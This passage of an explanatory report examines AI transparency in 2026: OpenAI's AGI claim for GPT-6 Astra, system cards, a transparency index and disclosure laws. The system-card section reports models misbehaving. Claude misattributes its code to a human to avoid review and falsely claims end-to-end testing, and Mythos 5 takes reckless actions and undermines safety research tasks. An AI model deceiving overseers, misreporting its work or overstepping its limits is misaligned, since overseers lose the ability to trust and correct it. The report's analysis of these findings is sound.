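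Reporters also gave different definitions of AGI to the readers whom Brockman had invited to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A few days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* used the definition in OpenAI's charter instead.

The critical newsletter Tech Trenches puts great weight on the 129 days between the amendment and the claim, but admits that the dates do not prove a motive. The dates do rule out saving money on payments to Microsoft as a motive, because claiming AGI could no longer reduce those payments after April. OpenAI had other commercial reasons to impress people, including the stock market listing for which it had confidentially filed in June.

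### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

One of OpenAI's most striking results came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal, then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and people can solve every game.

A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects it to the game and controls what information carries over between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries over only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before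 it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the lowest reasoning setting and OpenAI's memory features than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. Memory evidently made much more difference than extra reasoning.

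OpenAI has a fair case for the higher score. Human players don't forget their reasoning after every move, and any developer who uses OpenAI's models can turn on the same features. In August, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had called general-purpose settings acceptable if they were open to all users and not developed for the test. He objected to harnesses built to solve the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

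The higher score is much less convincing as a sign of AGI. ARC Prize believes that an AGI should be able to solve the test in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July, cleared every level. The model had scored 30.2% without it. If a near-perfect score with that much help were enough, Anthropic would have had a claim to AGI before OpenAI did.

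OpenAI's results table listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected the impression it gave. In the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. The Decoder's August article also suggests that Sol was better than 7.8% implies, because OpenAI claimed that two extra settings lifted it above Opus 5. Even so, a gain of 55 points in the same harness is a very large improvement for one generation of models.

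On ARC Prize's test, using the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. It declined to call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the open-ended real world. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

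### The missing test of economic work

Puzzle scores don't show whether a model meets the charter's standard of economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, comes closer because it measures how models do on tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the launch post and the system card, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also noted that there was no economic-work benchmark.

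Tech Trenches concedes that leaving out a test doesn't show that the result was bad. It also concedes that GDPval uses single tasks, so even a high score would not show that a model could hold a job for months. OpenAI did publish a score for AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete business tasks that involve several steps and programs. Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for Sol, but OpenAI gave no human result. Readers can't tell from the launch table whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

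Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, ranked Astra below Sol on its own version of GDPval. The Next Web describes what appears to be the same result as a fall of roughly 80 points on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, this would mean Sol's work won about 61 of every 100 direct comparisons. Astra gained about as many points on longer pieces of office work, so it had not become worse at every kind of work. Neither rating compares the models with people. But if economic work is the standard, it is hard to see why the AGI era should have begun with Astra and not with the model before it.

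### Supporters and sceptics

The best argument for Brockman's view is the breadth of what Astra can do. It can operate ordinary software through the screen, without a special connection to each program, so in principle it can attempt almost any task that people do at a desk. It has also contributed to mathematical research. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. A mathematician recently lowered that figure to 240, and OpenAI has published a proof, made with Astra's help, that lowers it to 186. This combination of skills might have impressed a sceptic in 2019 who had read OpenAI's description of AGI from that year.

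Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the chips the industry depends on, so his opinion adds little independent support.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. This is a good objection if AGI has to match all human abilities. It matters less under the charter, since a system could fail at some tasks a child can do and still outperform people at most paid work. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because generality is hard to capture in one test.

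Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions of AGI. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. "Smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at which tasks and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support the judgement. If her argument is right, the term is too vague for Brockman to show that Astra qualifies or for a critic to show that it doesn't.

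Both sides were probably arguing about OpenAI's second-best model. Axios described the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI revealed five days after the launch, as more powerful than Astra. OpenAI very likely already had that model when Brockman asked people to make up their own minds, but they could try only Astra.

### Integral AI's claim

Nine months before Astra, a small company had made a bigger claim with far less evidence. In a press release of 8 December 2025, Integral AI (2025), a Tokyo firm led by the former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, announced that it had successfully tested the "world's first AGI-capable model". The company had developed the model itself and had also chosen the criteria for AGI. The model was supposed to learn new skills by itself and without significant risks or side effects. According to HostZealot's *Japanese Startup Claims Creation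 of AGI*, it was also supposed to use about as much energy as a person learning the same skills.

These are sensible requirements for an AI system, and the one on energy is stricter than anything in OpenAI's charter. But to support its claim, Integral AI offered only an interactive sandbox and some demonstrations, with no results on standard tests that would let anyone compare its model with others. HostZealot found no objective evidence beyond the press release, and no independent group appears to have tested the model since.

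Danaylov (2025) interviewed Tarifi and, in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, called his announcement a credible claim that AGI, or at least its foundation, might have arrived. An interviewer can judge whether an idea sounds plausible, but needs measurements to know whether the system works as described.

Brockman and Integral AI both chose their own standard for AGI, but ARC Prize was able to publish scores for Astra on the day of the launch, including one that OpenAI probably did not want publicized. Integral AI's model has had no such outside tests, so the most anyone can fairly conclude is that the company has not supported its claim. The model might be better than the demonstrations suggest, but there is no good reason to assume so.

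### What follows from saying it, or from keeping quiet

Brockman's remarks had no known contractual effect. OpenAI still owed Microsoft its share of revenue, Microsoft kept its licence, and Amazon had already paid.

They had no effect on official oversight either. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence or approval, according to The Next Web. OpenAI submitted Astra voluntarily, and Brockman said officials had not asked for changes. He declined to explain how the review worked when Forlini pressed him. In the European Union, the Commission can evaluate a model once it is on the market if the documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. Neither system requires officials to decide whether the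 model is AGI.

The US government and OpenAI do classify models by criteria other than AGI. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". OpenAI's safety framework had more practical effect on Astra than talk of AGI did. OpenAI found that the model had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability, so it slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers.

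A company that privately concluded it had built AGI would therefore not have to announce it for that reason alone. It might have to report particular dangers, and it could not lawfully deceive investors about something important to them, whether or not it used the term "AGI". The October 2025 contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to disclose such a conclusion, but since April 2026 the company has been able to keep it secret without losing any known benefit under that contract.

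## What do companies publish when they announce a system?

Frontier developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. Some laws now require such reports, but the custom is older than the laws, and companies still choose most of what goes into a card. They also have some freedom to decide whether a model needs one.

### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write plausible news stories. It published a paper and sample texts but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. Some researchers suspected that holding back the full model was a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders knew from the first day that the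 full model existed, how large it was and what kind of text OpenAI had trained it on.

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in the same year, as a short document on a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Model cards have since become an industry norm, as François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) note in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Most of the two million or more models on Hugging Face now come with some documentation of this kind.

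OpenAI was much less open about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report covered the model's test results and risks but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons, without saying which reason applied to which detail.

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four other companies voluntarily promised President Biden's administration that they would publish a report on every significant new model they released *to the public*. Each report would describe the model's safety tests and main limitations. The promise applied only to models more powerful than those already available.

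A larger group of companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Fortune (2025) says they promised to disclose what their models can do and what people shouldn't use them for, and to be open about risk assessments and their outcomes. The companies kept the right to withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit. Each company decides for itself what meets these conditions, and neither agreement sets a penalty for breaking a promise.

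### The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The card Anthropic published on 9 June 2026 is more than 300 pages long. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards. The page counts below are based on the card's table of contents.

| Part of the card | Pages | What Anthropic reports | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
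| Introduction | 3 | Kinds of training data, the web crawler, new safeguards | How the crawler behaves on the outsider's own website |
| Catastrophic risks | 42 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, overall risk from misaligned behaviour | Very little without special access |
| Hacking | 12 | Test scores and attempts to get around the safeguards | Whether Fable 5's safeguards hold |
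| Harmful requests | 18 | Refusals, child safety, self-harm, political bias | Much of it, by sending Fable 5 similar requests |
| Work as an agent | 11 | Malicious tasks and hidden instructions in web pages or files | Fable 5's behaviour on similar tasks |
| Alignment | 119 | Deception, recklessness, awareness of being in a test | Fable 5's behaviour, but not its internal activity |
| Model welfare | 34 | Interviews with the model, its preferences, signs of distress | Fable 5's answers in similar interviews |
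| Abilities | 56 | Scores in coding, mathematics, office work and science | Fable 5's scores on public tests |

Anthropic explains how it trained the model in less than a page. It describes the data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text that other models generated. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists what Anthropic did not disclose: the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods. OpenAI had withheld nearly the same details about GPT-4 three years earlier. Anthropic also writes that its crawler obeys websites' instructions about which pages it may collect. A website's owner can test this claim fairly easily by looking for violations in the server's records.

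The judgements in the chapter on catastrophic risks are the most important and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model does not cross the threshold for *novel* weapons, but calls this much less clear than for earlier models. It also believes Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced attacker. Customers can't test this with Fable 5, because its safeguards block the relevant requests.

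On automated AI research, Anthropic concludes that the model remains well below its human engineers, and METR's outside tests supported this. The card also includes five examples of the model's failures at work. In one, Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code so that it could avoid a second review. In another, it said it had tested some work from end to end when it had not. These admissions are useful because nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered the failures. Anthropic also gives four examples of how its staff used the model, but the table of contents lists no section on how many employees had access or how long they had used it before release.

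The longest chapter is on alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are wrong. Only someone with access to the model's weights can repeat the analysis of its internal activity.

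In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that outsiders can't reproduce several of the best scores, because some depend on Anthropic's private testing software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers can't select. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but thought Anthropic gave more information than either on how its models compare with competitors'.

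Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic plays down areas where Mythos 5 got worse. The card reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than earlier versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's executive summary omits this result and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Simula's criticism is fair here, even if the rate started out low, because many readers will read only the summary. Its criticism is weaker on self-harm, where Anthropic admits to "some regressions" in the summary.

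Independent testers could try Fable 5, but its safeguards complicated the results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also on DeepLearning.AI, testers who triggered a safeguard usually got a refusal. They could count it as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis, which had access before launch, saw Opus 4.8 take over on roughly 8% of tasks. Mythos 5 was open only to partners and invited testers, so no independent tester could check its scores. Simula's analysis reports that Anthropic had already shut down both models worldwide to comply with an emergency US export-control directive.

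A card can also change after publication. On 11 June Anthropic changed a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models, and rewrote the card's description of it. The new safeguard routes such requests to an Opus model. Simula describes a measure, presumably the original safeguard, that reduced performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the chapter it summarised.

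In September, Anthropic returned to the higher rating of "low" in the card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents in its hacking tests that had come to light over the summer had made the company less certain. The June card contained only what Anthropic knew at the time and chose to include.

Few customers are likely to read a 300-page system card. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* and found that 53% of those who build AI products thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of ordinary users. The survey relied partly on the researchers' acquaintances, and it covered AI transparency in general, so it is only indirect evidence about system cards. But the gap is consistent with specialists writing the cards for other specialists.

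### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a safety report, which critics considered a breach of the White House and Seoul promises. Google published a model card about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

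Google had labelled the March version experimental, which may explain the delay but did not help the people already using it. A spokesperson said that Google would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kahn and Nolan report that the same expert warned this might leave out versions adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

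OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and did not plan to write one. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". This is a reasonable defence under the White House commitments, which covered only models that advanced the frontier. It is less reassuring in practice, because OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, even though it outperformed some current models at programming.

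xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no published safety tests. It had not made the White House commitments but had joined the ones in Seoul. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed, and published one in August. Meta did publish a card for Llama 4 that spring, but experts criticised it for being as thin as Google's.

The closest case in 2026 is GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March. That day's system card covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking, a cheaper and less capable option. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out the omission and argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of work with catastrophic potential, including biological research. They had noticed the omission only because one of them had spent $6,000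 testing an earlier Pro model by mistake.

Mahajan and the co-author later added a correction saying that Pro is probably the same model as Thinking, with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. OpenAI had treated Pro versions this way since o3-pro in 2025. On this view, if the underlying model is safe, running it many times is safe too, and a separate card would add little.

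That argument works only if the underlying model is well below the danger threshold. OpenAI acknowledged this in its system card for GPT-5, where it reported testing the Pro version separately on biology because the ordinary version was already close to the "High" level and repeated attempts could raise the score. It may have run the same check on GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the result. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that the system posed a catastrophic risk, but they complained that outsiders had no figures from which to judge.

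Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results specific to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run private tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, who would also score lower if every minor release were counted. But it found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model covering hacking, biology and loss of control, which the largest American developers routinely cover.

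### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Single lapses don't show whether companies are becoming more open or more secretive overall. The best-known attempt to measure this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition.

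The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and electricity. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and the remaining 36 cover its use and effects. For each indicator, they write a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. For example, to earn the point for web crawling, a company has to name its crawler and explain how websites can opt out. The researchers then discuss the scores with the companies, which can clarify their practices or publish more.

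The 13 companies in the 2025 edition scored an average of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, and that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

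The average fell partly because the set of companies changed. The researchers added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI in 2025, and all four scored 32 or less. The other nine companies averaged about 49. Several companies from the 2024 edition had also dropped out, so that figure and the 2024 average of 58 still cover different groups.

The researchers also changed the test by adding new subjects, merging old indicators and setting a higher standard for some of those they kept. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. In 2024, companies had earned many of their points by disclosing new information in those reports. Anthropic and Mistral did not write their own in 2025, so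 the researchers searched for public information about them.

There is still good evidence that some companies became less open. Wan and colleagues found companies that had stopped disclosing what they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores at Meta and Mistral also fell much further than those at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, which lost between two and six points under the same new rules. But the 17-point drop in the average does not measure how much more secretive the industry became.

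A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is open about danger, because disclosing water use counts as much as naming the outside groups that tested a model before release. The index's top three companies, including IBM, all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

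The index also covers only what companies have released. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists one flagship model for each company, such as Claude 4 for Anthropic and o3 for OpenAI. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out in December 2025. One indicator is for disclosing a roadmap of upcoming models, and another is for disclosing how a company divides its computing power among its teams. A company could score 98 without disclosing either, and could be using a much stronger model internally that the researchers never considered.

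The 2025 edition of the index was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported its findings in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The index therefore has no scores yet for the models and incidents of 2026.

### Announcing a model without releasing it

The White House promise applies when a company releases a model to the public, not when it only announces one. So OpenAI and Anthropic could publish mathematics from unreleased models without the promise requiring safety reports on those models. In Seoul, companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training, but they did not promise to publish a separate report on every model they keep for themselves.

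In April 2026, Anthropic went beyond the White House wording by publishing a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use. WaveSpeedAI (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, compared the card with documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company found no earlier case of a developer publishing such a detailed card for a model it had chosen not to release. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 is a partial precedent, but it was mainly a research paper, not a report on safety tests.

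The Mythos Preview card included test results, a description of the risks and Anthropic's reasons for restricting access, but it came out six weeks after staff had begun using the model. Other developers could also publish a card for an unreleased model, or publish one as soon as internal use begins. They have made no general promise to do either. If OpenAI never releases its mathematics model, the White House commitments will never require a report on it.

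## What must companies disclose by law?

California law already requires the largest developers to tell state officials about some of the risks of models they use only internally. The public has no right to see these reports. New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely resemble California's, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules mostly start to apply when a model reaches the market.

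The laws cover companies based on computing power, revenue or presence in a market. They set different duties for training a model, using it internally, releasing it and discovering that something has gone wrong, so a company with an unreleased model has only some of these duties.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then asked a group of experts how California should approach the most advanced models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the group proposed a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies would publish more about their systems and outsiders would have ways to check what they published. Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill than SB 1047, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*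 (2025).

Under the definitions in AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. A company therefore can't escape the law by never releasing the model. But outsiders rarely know how much computing power went into a model, so they may not know whether the law covers its developer. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

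A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define. It must also cover the protection of unreleased weights and the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Legislators recognised that a model can be dangerous even when only employees use it (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). But a framework describes procedures, so it need not reveal which models the company has.

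The public learns about a particular model when the company deploys it. By then, the developer must have published a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information meets the requirement. California has made part of an industry custom compulsory, although a company could comply with a card much shorter than Anthropic's 300-page one.

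SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Before the law passed, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. They found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. SB 53's definition excludes internal use, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its own staff use. This remains true if the company publishes the model's work, as OpenAI did with its model's mathematics.

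A restricted release to a third party counts as deployment, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Claude Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, as seems likely, Anthropic probably had to publish some kind of report by the model's restricted release on 7 April 2026. It is less clear whether Anthropic had to publish one in March, because a company can plausibly describe customers who try a model early as evaluators.

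A separate duty applies even to a model that stays secret permanently. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what these summaries should include about internal deployment. A company could apparently discuss its internal models in general terms without naming any of them or giving a test score.

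"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The rules on incidents are also narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's use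 of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which caused no known injuries, unless their behaviour met the criteria for deception.

Internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual incident report containing only anonymised and combined information. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty, and only from a large developer. Even for the smallest of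 these companies, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a company makes them reasonably and in good faith. A company can therefore keep quiet in public about a dangerous model, but it can't falsely claim that the model is safe.

### New York and Illinois

On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it is closer to California's law than the earlier version was, but has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if it is still investigating. The definition of an incident is the same as California's,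 so the shorter deadline applies to the same small group of events.

New York also requires quarterly summaries about internal use. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets this office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for details that California's law leaves to the company.

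A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, so the duty can apply during training. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will be able to see who builds frontier models but not what they have built recently.

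The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would not cover a secret model that a company trained in Texas and used only in San Francisco. The Act would probably apply if staff in a New York office also used the model.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of New York's law dropped the third-party audits that were in earlier drafts. Illinois has since become the first state to require them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

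The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer has complied with the rules on its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company can insist on confidentiality. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor would have good reason to ask which models the staff use, so hiding a model from the auditor might be harder than hiding it from the public.

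### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold the American states use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must also test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society, so it is much broader than California's "catastrophic risk".

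Most of the information that companies must disclose goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. Companies must keep technical documentation and give it to the office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content, but it gives the public little idea of what a model can do.

These duties fall on a "provider", meaning a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reproduces the Commission's examples, which include downloads, mobile apps and cloud services. The Commission also counts a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

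A company that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would probably meet this test. The case is harder if the model does AI research, such as designing the company's next chatbot and writing most of its code. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to a product. The company could reply that the Act excludes research and development on models before they reach the market. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

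According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the systemic-risk threshold or the company expects it to. In principle, officials could therefore learn of a model during training, before its release. But the Commission also describes this duty as applying to models that companies are going to place on the EU market. A company that intends to keep its model to itself could argue that it isn't a provider and owes no notice, and outsiders can't easily check what it intends.

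A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues note that the model report a company sends to the AI Office under Measure 7.1 of the safety chapter must describe how the company has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This is more specific than anything in SB 53 about internal use. However, the report is required only for models being placed on the market, so officials may learn how staff used a model before its release, but they don't get a report on one that never reaches the market.

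Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. The Act caps each fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, if the model has a link to New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
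| Main triggers | Training, internal use, deployment, incidents | Same, plus a statement before operating in the state | Same as New York, plus annual audits | Placing on the market; notice may come earlier |
| Who receives the information | The public for frameworks and deployed models; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the emergency management agency; the Attorney General for incidents and audits | Mainly the AI Office |
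| How soon | Report by deployment; summaries usually quarterly; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same, but 72 hours for most incidents | Same as New York; audits from 2028 | Notice within two weeks; serious incidents without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
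| Does it cover a model that is never released? | Yes, mainly through confidential summaries | Yes, if it has a link to New York | Yes, and an auditor checks compliance | Only for some internal uses |

### A company with a secret AGI

Suppose a company in San Francisco has annual revenue of $10 billion and sells AI models in Europe. It trains a new model from scratch with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its managers come to believe the model is AGI. They let staff use it for research in California and tell nobody outside the company. The table shows what the company would have to disclose under the laws in force in December 2026.

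| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | The published framework must cover the company's frontier models. No notice of this one. | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, if the company plans to place it on the market. Otherwise probably nothing. |
| Managers conclude that it is AGI | Nothing | Nothing |
| Staff start to use it extensively | The company must review risks and safeguards as its framework requires. No public report. | Nothing if the use is purely internal. The full duties apply if it is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. |
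| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
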